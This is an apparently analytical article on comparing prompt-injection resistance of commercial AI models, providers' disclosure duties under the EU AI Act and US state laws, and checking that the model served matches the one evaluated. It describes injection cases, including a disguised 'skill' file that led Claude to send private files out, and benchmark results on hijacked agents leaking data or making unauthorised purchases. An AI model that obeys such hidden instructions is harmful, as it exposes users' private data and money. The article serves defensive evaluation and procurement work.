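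None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in the browser test succeeded with auto mode on, but this result needs the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says that the result applies to Anthropic's own software, but more people will see the headline than the qualification. For a developer on the API, the nearest figure in the card is 3.70%, or 4.30% without thinking. Even for Cowork's users, the zero is consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 2% of similar environments. That estimate uses a sample size of 129 rather than 1,290 because attempts in the same environment are too similar to count as independent.

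The zero also covers only attacks through a browser. In January 2026, days after Cowork's launch, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a file disguised as a harmless "skill" document. Once the file was in a folder connected to Cowork, Claude sent private files through an address on the approved list. According to the VentureBeat report, the attack worked against Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

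The safeguards behind a "with safeguards" result can also change. In late 2025 Anthropic compared two generations of protection for its browser extension, using an adaptive attacker with 100 tries per environment. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Opus 4.8, the browser rate with safeguards fell from 0.5% in the May card to 0.08% in the July card. The rate without safeguards was 31.5% on 129 environments in both cards, so the test was very probably the same and the safeguards stronger.

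System prompts are another protection that API customers may not get. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat site, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. It largely dealt with some child-safety problems in Mythos 5 by changing the site's system prompt, while it worked on a training fix for future models. API customers write their own system prompts, so they would not have received that change automatically. These examples concern harmful requests from users rather than hidden instructions in emails, but they show the same gap between product and API.

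OpenAI is less specific. Its Gray Swan result for GPT-6 Astra comes from a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). OpenAI does not specify in that passage which safeguards were on or whether API requests pass through them. It does monitor all outside use of Astra that involves tools, presumably including use through the API, for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. It gives no figure for how many injections this monitoring stops.

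In another test in the same card, OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and counted outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases, but only 8.0% when OpenAI added a policy describing when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy made little difference for Astra, whose rate went from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users, but developers who write an application from scratch should check whether they have to supply one themselves.

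Google's own assistant, Gemini, has even more layers of protection. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* gives an example close to the mailbox firm's problem, in which a user asks Gemini to look through past emails to explain a high electricity bill, and one of the emails hides an instruction to leak private details. Classifiers scan the email before the planning model reads it. The model also checks for injections, and fixed rules outside the model limit which web addresses it can contact. Another program reviews proposed actions and should require the user's confirmation before any with serious consequences. Google says the fixed rules are needed because no detector catches every attempt, a reason that applies to any developer.

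The model's trained resistance to attacks is the only defense certain to come with the model. A firm that rents Gemini and connects it to a mailbox should assume that it has to build the other defenses itself, or find out which ones Google offers separately.

### A shared benchmark, reported in different ways

Since the spring, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported results on the same outside benchmark, which grew out of a public competition run by Gray Swan. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and no model resisted every attack. The research paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Their involvement probably helped the benchmark catch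 on, but it also means that some companies helped design a test that customers now use to compare them.

For the version in the Opus 5 card, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios. The benchmark keeps 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. A success means that the agent did something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The figure that the companies report is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries:

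| Model | Attacks in the benchmark | Safeguards | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | Off | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Anthropic's card | 1,130 | Unknown | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's card | 1,810 | Unclear | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | On | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores because OpenAI used a larger set for one of them, which includes attacks from April 2026. Comparing Sol's 20.0% from one card with Astra's 8.5% from the other would understate OpenAI's progress. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models, which is another reason not to compare scores across cards.

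Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public endpoints, the same kind of connection a customer uses, and could not tell whether extra safeguards were running. That makes the test less controlled, but Sol's 20.0% may be closer to what an API customer gets than a figure from OpenAI's own laboratory would be.

Sol appears in both sets, so it allows a rough comparison of Opus 5 and Astra. On the smaller set, attackers succeeded against Sol ten times as often as against Opus 5. On the larger set, they succeeded against Sol about three times as often as against Astra. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra does, especially since Astra had safeguards and Opus 5 did not. But Sol's set-up may have differed between the two tests, and the April attacks may work better against one company's models than another's. Anthropic declines to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro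 directly with the other models because the competition's participants had attacked it while creating the attacks, so the set was partly fitted to its weaknesses.

Google previously had no published attack success rate and now has a very low one. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports a 0.7% rate for Gemini 4 Argon on Gray Swan's benchmark, and no successful attacks against Carbon. The article does not give the number of tries. If 0.7% is the rate for a single try, Argon is about as resistant as Opus 4.8, at 0.5%. If it is the rate within 15 tries, Argon is more resistant than every model in the table. Carbon may be more resistant still, but Google is giving it to selected cyber defenders first, so the mailbox firm can't rent it yet.

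Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, far longer than the brief statement about Gemini 3, but its results can still be hard to interpret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the report and judged Argon's resistance to injection plausibly among the best. He also complained that he often had no way to tell what a score meant, and that Google changed which older model it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead.

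Results like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced API prices for GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, which gives customers an obvious reason to switch. The 8.5% result does not carry over to the new model, and developers cannot assume that a newer model is more resistant. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse during its work on the 6.2 models and adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are a different attack from injection, but GPT-5.5's connector score shows that resistance to injection can get worse too. The same caution applies to anyone moving from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 or 5.2.

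A reporting standard would save readers much of this work. Researchers have proposed general formats for reporting AI evaluations, including STREAM, which began with chemical and biological tests, and Evaluation Cards. A useful entry for prompt injection could be short. It would state the unit, the number of tries, the configuration tested, which models the attackers had practised on, and whether API customers get the same safeguards.

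Standardising the test itself would be harder, because a fixed set of attacks becomes less useful for comparing models as they learn to resist it. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark on which its models had come close to a perfect score. OpenAI has dropped the connectors test for the same reason, months after GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on it. These decisions make sense for engineers who need to tell good models from better ones, but they leave customers without a continuous record. That is a reason for providers to run the old and new tests side by side for at least one release.

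### What the mailbox firm can conclude

If the firm is choosing between Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through their makers' APIs, the published results are enough to rank Opus 5 first on resistance to injection. It beat Opus 4.8 in all three of Anthropic's settings and on the Gray Swan benchmark. Its tenfold lead over Sol comes from a competitor's card, but differences in set-up could not easily explain a gap that large. The firm might still choose another model for its cost, speed or quality of work.

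The results also give the firm reason to plan for some attacks to succeed. When Opus 5 ran without safeguards, attackers succeeded within ten tries in 11 of 129 browser environments, and within 200 tries in a third of the coding scenarios. If an assistant can read bank details and email strangers, the firm should not rely on the model alone to keep those details out of the emails.

None of these cards gives the firm the probability that an attacker will hijack its own assistant. Tests on browsers, code and desktops do not measure how an assistant handles a mailbox. The closest published test was OpenAI's connectors evaluation, which used known attacks and no longer exists. The Gray Swan agents do work with material such as emails and documents, but the headline figures average over coding, desktop and tool-use scenarios, which hides the differences that determine whether a particular application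 is weak. The firm also has to trust that the snapshot in the card is the one that answers its requests.

The firm cannot estimate how many attacks will succeed by multiplying the 0.2% that Opus 5 scored on a single Gray Swan attempt by the number of emails it receives. Nearly all of those emails are honest, and attackers will not pick their methods at random from a benchmark. If hidden text in a spreadsheet happens to defeat the firm's particular combination of instructions and tools, the success rate of attacks on the firm could be closer to the 40% in Opus 5's weakest browser environments.

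## Asking the provider for more: legal rights to information and their limits

The mailbox firm can ask the provider the questions the system cards leave open, but whether the provider must answer depends largely on where the firm does business. Customers have the strongest claim to an answer in the European Union.

### Two sets of documents under EU law

The EU's AI Act, which legislators amended in summer 2026, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include all the commercial models compared so far. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of such a model must prepare two sets of documents. The first covers training and testing, including "the results of its evaluation", and goes on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. The second goes to companies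 that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

The second set must also contain at least the items on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page. These include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of its inputs, and the technical means of integrating it. The provider must describe the data it used for training, testing and validation, but the annex does not list test results. For the most capable models, Annex XI, the list for authorities, also includes evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming.

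If the mailbox firm operates in the EU, it probably qualifies for the second set. The Act treats a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service for its own use as a provider of that system. A company that only subscribes to a finished assistant is a "deployer" and has no claim under this article. The firm can ask before it signs a contract, because the duty covers companies that intend to integrate the model. The article doesn't mention a contract, so a firm that uses Claude through Amazon can plausibly send its questions to Anthropic.

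### Whether an attack success rate is a "limitation"

The argument for a narrow reading is that legislators included "results of its evaluation" in the documents for authorities but left it out of the documents for customers a few lines later. Annex XII supports this reading, since it lists details as specific as the maximum size of inputs but doesn't mention test results. A provider could also argue that a sentence such as "the model may follow instructions hidden in documents" does describe a limitation, and that the article expressly protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

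The broader reading rests on the structure of the customers' half, which requires the documents to convey a good understanding of the model *and* contain the items in the annex. If the annex were enough, the first requirement would add nothing, and lawyers usually avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. The annex is also expressly a minimum. A tendency to follow instructions from strangers is a limitation in the ordinary sense, and a developer who learns only that injection "may" succeed cannot tell a model that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that fails once in three. On this reading, customers get as much of the full record given to authorities as they need to understand the model.

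The broader reading seems better for success rates and test conditions, but it doesn't cover much else. A developer can understand a model's limitations without seeing transcripts or the text of attacks, and the article doesn't oblige a provider to run a new test on mailboxes at a customer's request. A provider that already publishes success rates by setting, as Anthropic does, could reasonably reply that its system card covers most of what it must disclose. A customer has a stronger argument against a provider that has published only a single score or a claim of "increased resistance". Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled the question.

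### The form that providers fill in

Most large providers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, in which ticks beside each item mark who should receive it:

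| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | No | No | Yes |
| Data curation methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main steps of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact number of parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence of authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
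| Results of security evaluations | No field | No field | No field |

Providers are supposed to give developers their part of the documentation without being asked, while authorities have to request theirs. The closest the developers' part comes to testing is a field for extra assets such as evaluation code, which applies only if the provider has chosen to make them available. Providers also describe, in up to 300 words, the kinds of system into which the model can or should not be integrated, and this field could be more useful than it looks. A provider that knew its model was easy to hijack could use it to warn developers against connecting the model to both private files and outgoing email, but it could also just list typical uses.

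Authorities can still see evaluation results despite the missing field. For the most capable models, providers report evaluations to them in a separate document under the Code's safety chapter. Customers receive no equivalent document.

Evidence of authenticity shows where a model comes from and that it is the model it is claimed to be. If the provider distributes the model as a file, the form suggests a secure hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. For a model offered as a service, the form suggests the web address of the endpoint. The customer already has that address, and it can't show which weights the service is using. The authorities may therefore know little more than the customer about which model is running.

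### Asking for more than the form contains

Under Measure 1.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page reproduces, signatories also promise to publish contact details for developers and to answer requests for information beyond the form. They must reply within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request "save for exceptional circumstances".

The promise covers only information that is *necessary* for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, as far as these are relevant to the developer's own system. This condition helps the mailbox firm, because it can more easily justify a question about hidden instructions in spreadsheets once it has explained that its assistant opens spreadsheets from strangers. The measure also refers to enabling developers to comply with their duties under the Act, and a strict provider could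 argue that information must serve both purposes. The firm has few duties under the Act for an assistant that answers suppliers, so this argument would entitle it to almost nothing. The argument seems strained, because the promise would then be useless to the developers with the fewest duties.

The other limit is that a provider may withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information, and the measure doesn't oblige it to explain the refusal or offer a substitute. Like the general reasons for secrecy, this exception fits attack methods and classifier designs much better than a success rate.

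*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. X, whose AI business makes Grok, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Both must still give their customers the information Article 53 requires, but they haven't accepted the Code's 14-day deadline.

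OpenAI's contact point is a form for requesting model documentation on its *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page, and Google's is its *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page, which serves developers as well as authorities. Neither page describes what a developer will receive, so the only way to find out is to ask.

### Reports on the most capable models

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold.

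According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, these providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The last duty concerns thieves who might steal the weights or break into the provider's systems. It does not cover prompt injection, such as a stranger redirecting a customer's assistant with an email, though a customer could easily think it does.

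The adversarial testing is also narrow, because its purpose is to find systemic risks. In *The GPAI Code of Practice*, Gil Gasiola (2025) lists the risks that signatories assess by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control over AI, cyber offences, and harmful manipulation. A fake supplier email that extracts one firm's bank details would not normally count as a systemic risk. A provider could therefore fully meet this duty without testing its model in anything like a mailbox.

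The AI Office receives the detailed reports and must keep them confidential. The Code calls for a public summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and providers may remove material that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories recognise in the chapter's opening recitals that cooperation with downstream developers is important and may involve agreements to share information. But this recital is a statement of principle that sets no deadline and specifies no information that a customer can demand.

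### Stronger rights for high-risk systems

The mailbox firm would have a stronger claim to information if its assistant also sorted job applications. Employment is one of the areas in which the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk, and the developer of a high-risk system must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It can hardly meet them without the model supplier's help, so the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the developer needs.

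The written-agreement rule dates from the original Act, but the 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies it covers. Before that, providers could have argued that a rented model was not a "component". The same amendments list specific things to hand over, including known limitations, failure modes, and targeted access for testing, but this list applies only when someone turns an existing AI *system* into a high-risk one and the original provider has to help. The original provider can avoid that duty by clearly specifying that nobody may convert its system in this way. A company that rents out a model has only the general duty to agree on what is necessary.

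The new wording has little drafting history to clarify what it requires. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the value-chain changes first emerged in the final negotiations. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to settle failure modes, model updates, testing, audit rights and incident support in their contracts. The customer would also have to wait for its stronger position, because the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

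The most detailed proposal for such agreements is Schnurr's (2026) *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. He suggests that suppliers may need to share possible vulnerabilities, the safeguards they have added, the scope of their tests, and updates or patches. He proposes that the more a model affects the risks of the finished system, the more information the system's developer should be able to request. Suppliers would volunteer information that a customer could not know to ask for, such as a change to the model, and answer requests about matters that depend on the customer's application.

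Schnurr also argues that a request should relate to a specific legal duty, since a supplier with many customers could otherwise receive more speculative questions than it can handle. If a vulnerability is too sensitive to share with customers, the supplier could disclose it to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, though Schnurr acknowledges that the Act currently has no stand-alone legal basis for this. That would be a reasonable compromise for a customer if the third party could report any problems it found.

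Schnurr's proposal that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms is harder to accept. Article 25(4), the written-agreement rule, does not provide for this, and if every large provider put the exclusion into its standard terms, most customers could lose the right. Schnurr answers that an exclusion should not protect a supplier that knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. A provider whose sales team had helped design the recruitment tool would then lose the protection, but one that sold API access to an account it never looked at would probably keep it. CERRE's members, including Microsoft and Apple, supported or contributed to the project, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

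A developer that rents a model through a cloud platform may have no contract with the company that trained the model. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of contracts, so that the developer asks the host and the host asks the model provider. This is more practical than a separate agreement with every supplier, but it adds a party that can delay the answer or not know it. Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) largely does not specify what the companies further up the chain owe one another.

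### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 53 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, but this extension has little effect on a firm choosing among 2026 models.

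The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and another about copyright and summaries of training data. The AI Office does not seem to have asked in either set whether customers were getting the information they are due under Article 53.

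In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that the requests did not establish any violation. The Commission can also test a model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how providers must give the Commission access and how the Commission protects their confidential information. Customers have no right to see the results of these tests.

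A developer who gets no proper answer can complain using the form on the European Commission's page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). According to activeMind.legal, the complaint must explain why the developer counts as a downstream provider and include the model provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach. The developer must use this channel rather than the Commission's general complaints tool, which does not accept complaints about model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

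The complaint is confidential but not anonymous, so the firm must identify itself to the regulator in a dispute with a supplier it may depend on. The Commission gives complainants a reference number but no date by which it will decide. A complaint can lead to an investigation, but it does not entitle the firm to the missing document. As of early December 2026, no fine under these rules and no complaint from a downstream developer appeared to be public. Complaints may well have been filed without becoming public, since the Commission handles them in confidence.

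Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to hand over documentation would help customers more than a fine paid to the EU.

### What three American states require

No federal law in the United States gives customers a general right to a model's security evaluations, and the best-known state laws mostly require disclosures meant for other audiences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

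SB 53 entitles customers to no more information than the public. The results in the reports it requires need only cover catastrophic risk, which the law limits to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They can therefore leave out whether an assistant leaks bank details. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for a false or missing report. Developers must give people a way to contact them, but the law doesn't require them to answer a customer's technical questions.

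New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The governor signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Customers will be able to read the frameworks but will have no right to see the evaluations behind them.

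Colorado is different because its law requires developers to give information directly to their business customers. Legislators delayed the original 2024 law and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. Developers must provide documentation on matters such as intended uses and known limitations, but only for tools that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. The law would not help a firm that uses a model to answer questions about invoices, and it mainly addresses unfair treatment of individuals rather than resistance to attack.

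### Trust portals, certificates and questionnaires

A firm without a legal right to information can still ask for it as a customer. Large providers run trust portals, websites where business customers can download security documents, sometimes after signing a confidentiality agreement. The documents usually include a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the company's controls over areas such as access to customer data, and certificates for standards such as ISO 27001 on information security. Some providers also hold a certificate for ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI.

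These documents help with part of the firm's decision, because they can show whether the provider limits which employees can read stored emails, or has a procedure for handling a break-in. But a provider could pass a SOC 2 audit with a model that obeys every hidden instruction it reads, because the auditor examines the company's controls, not the model's behaviour. ISO 42001 is specifically about managing AI, but an organisation can have an orderly process for assessing AI risks and still sell a model that is easy to hijack. A summary of a penetration test, in which hired hackers attack a company's systems, may likewise cover the servers and leave out the model.

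Questionnaires are the other common route, and there is now some evidence on what they produce. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. The FactSheet is a set of 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments put to companies selling them AI. More than 300 public bodies use it. The researchers analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale and settled disagreements by discussion.

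Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for describing uses and limits on context. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a metric. Some of the other FactSheets gave a number that readers could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test data. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Twenty-two FactSheets disclosed little or no relevant information about training data.

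The interviews help to explain this. The coalition of governments behind the FactSheet publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Agencies often wanted evidence to judge quality by, though some cared more about whether the product solved their problem. When technical answers lacked detail, agencies often relied on certificates such as SOC 2, because there was no comparable certificate for how a model behaves.

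Kuehnert and colleagues see more value in the FactSheet as the start of a conversation. An agency employee described a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. This is encouraging, but it is one person's account, and a small firm using OpenAI's API will rarely have that kind of trust with its provider.

The findings don't transfer directly to large model providers. Eight of the nine vendors interviewed had no more than 50 people, and they sold finished products to governments. The study also measured how much vendors disclosed, rather than how well their products worked, and security was not its focus. It describes vendors shifting responsibility to the third parties they relied on, so some of the gaps may have started with those third parties, since a vendor that rents a closed model can't pass on results it never received.

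Still, the study suggests how to write better questions. A firm that asks "How do you evaluate security?" in an open text box will probably get a paragraph about the provider's commitment to security. The firm should instead ask privately for specific numbers and make it easy for the provider to admit it has no result.

### A request for the email assistant

An EU firm could send the following to the provider's contact point before it commits to a model:

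> We intend to integrate [model and snapshot] into an assistant that reads email from strangers, searches our internal files and sends replies. We will use the model through [your API, or the name of the host]. To understand the model's limitations for this purpose, we request the following information under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act and Measure 1.2 of the Code of Practice.
>
> 1. For your closest test of prompt injection through email or other outside content, how many scenarios did you use, with how many attempts in each? What share of attempts succeeded, and in how many scenarios did at least one succeed? What counted as success?
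> 2. Who or what carried out the attacks? Could the attacker adapt after a failure, and which models had it practised on?
> 3. Which snapshot, system prompt, tools and reasoning setting did you test? Which safeguards were on, and which of those will apply to our requests?
> 4. Did results differ between email text, attachments, calendar invitations and search results? Please name the weakest categories. We do not need the text of any attack.
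> 5. Have you changed the model or its safeguards since these tests, and how will you tell us about later changes?
>
> If you have no result for an item, please say so. If you are withholding one, please tell us why and whether you could share a range, share the result under a confidentiality agreement, or let an independent tester confirm it. We would be grateful for a reply within 14 days.

A firm that rents from a provider outside the Code should leave out Measure 1.2. A firm with no connection to the EU should leave out all the legal references and send the questions through its sales contact. A firm that uses a host should also send the third and fifth questions to the host, which may run its own safeguards or update the service on a different schedule.

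The last paragraph of the request matters because, without it, a provider that never tested attachments could send the same refusal as one that tested them and found a serious weakness. The firm should record a refusal as an unknown rather than assume the worst, since some providers will refuse everyone as a matter of policy. But it also shouldn't connect the assistant to its bank details while the risk from attachments is unknown.

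If the provider will answer only one question, the firm should press for an answer to the third. Safeguards accounted for most of the resistance in the browser results for Opus 4.8, and a provider can say which safeguards cover API requests without revealing how they work.

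## Checking that the model served is the model that was evaluated

Even if the provider answers every question and the results look good, the answers describe a model it tested some time ago, in a particular set-up. The firm's emails go to whatever now runs under that model's name, which may differ from what was tested.

Some model names are aliases that providers intentionally point to new versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Google automatically moves its Gemini aliases to each new stable version, and that Anthropic's aliases also "update over time". A developer can avoid this by requesting a snapshot, but a snapshot fixes at most the weights. The provider can still change its own instructions, its classifiers, its routing, or the numerical precision at which it runs the model.

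Those layers can matter a great deal. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic measured 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In about a fifth of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard was triggered and the older Opus 4.8 finished the task. Even a customer with proof of which weights were on the server would not know which model was going to answer.

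Changes can also happen by accident. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

### What nine providers let an outsider check

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that affects what users get and that the provider doesn't disclose. They wanted to know whether an outsider could establish a chain of custody from a published evaluation to the model that answers API requests. They scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions on matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. They also scored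 seven companies that host other people's models, for which the scorecard has four more questions.

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented snapshot that will not change | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Change notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
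| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the API serves the evaluated model | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 |

Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but mostly for launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of models already on sale.

One person scored all the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently. The totals, which range from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of a possible 37, therefore deserve some caution. They also combine security with things like notice periods. The zeros are more reliable, because for each question on which every company scored zero, the researchers searched documentation,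 archived pages and the appendices of system cards for a counterexample and found only near misses. A zero means that a company showed outsiders nothing, though it may well keep careful records internally.

OpenAI published a forty-page system card for GPT-5 with scores for several variants, which it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot produced the scores. A developer who has pinned a snapshot therefore can't tell whether the scores came from it. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so nobody outside the company can work out which revision applied to the tested model either.

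Anthropic comes closest to letting customers check this. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model identifiers have referred to fixed snapshots, and its system cards state that evaluations were run on the final snapshot unless otherwise specified. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes some exceptions. The Opus 4.8 scores used for comparison on one coding benchmark come from a near-final snapshot, and much of the biological testing used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that lacked the training against harmful requests. These choices are reasonable and Anthropic discloses them, but readers have to check which version of the model each result came from.

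Even a perfectly labelled evaluation would not show that the model being served is the one that was evaluated. The provider's server writes the model name in an API response, and nothing in the response ties that name to particular weights, instructions or classifiers. The web address that the EU's documentation form suggests as evidence of authenticity does not do so either.

A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months it served ten documented releases under that name. Customers could follow the changes in DeepSeek's release notes. A customer who tested the model once and left the code alone would have received each new release without an error message, while the test results went steadily out of date.

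### One name, several hosts

Two companies can also serve the same model differently, which matters to a firm that rents through a host. Microsoft applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it serves on Azure, and OpenAI's own API does not have this filter. A firm that read OpenAI's results and then bought through Azure would get a product different from, and quite possibly safer than, the one described in the card.

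Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. The extra months give customers time to switch to another model, but they also raise the question of who looks for new weaknesses in a model its maker has dropped.

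Precision, or how coarsely a host rounds the model's weights, is the hardest difference to see. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose it for each model. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. There is good evidence that such differences show up in the output. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers, each pair selling the same model, and could tell the two providers apart in 14 of them. They attribute this to rounding and low-level software differences, not to fraud. They did not test whether such differences make a model easier to hijack.

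Another host, Replicate, labels each model version with a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that tying an evaluation to a served model is technically possible, and that other companies just haven't offered it. Their argument is persuasive for record-keeping, but the customer still has to trust the host that the labelled version is the one that ran.

### The safeguards that Fable 5's users could not see

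On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier language models. Users would know when one of the first three was triggered. But Anthropic said on page 13 of the 319-page system card that if a request seemed aimed at building a rival model, it would make the answer less useful without telling the user. It might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or add a small set of retrained weights. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserves the original wording, including Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

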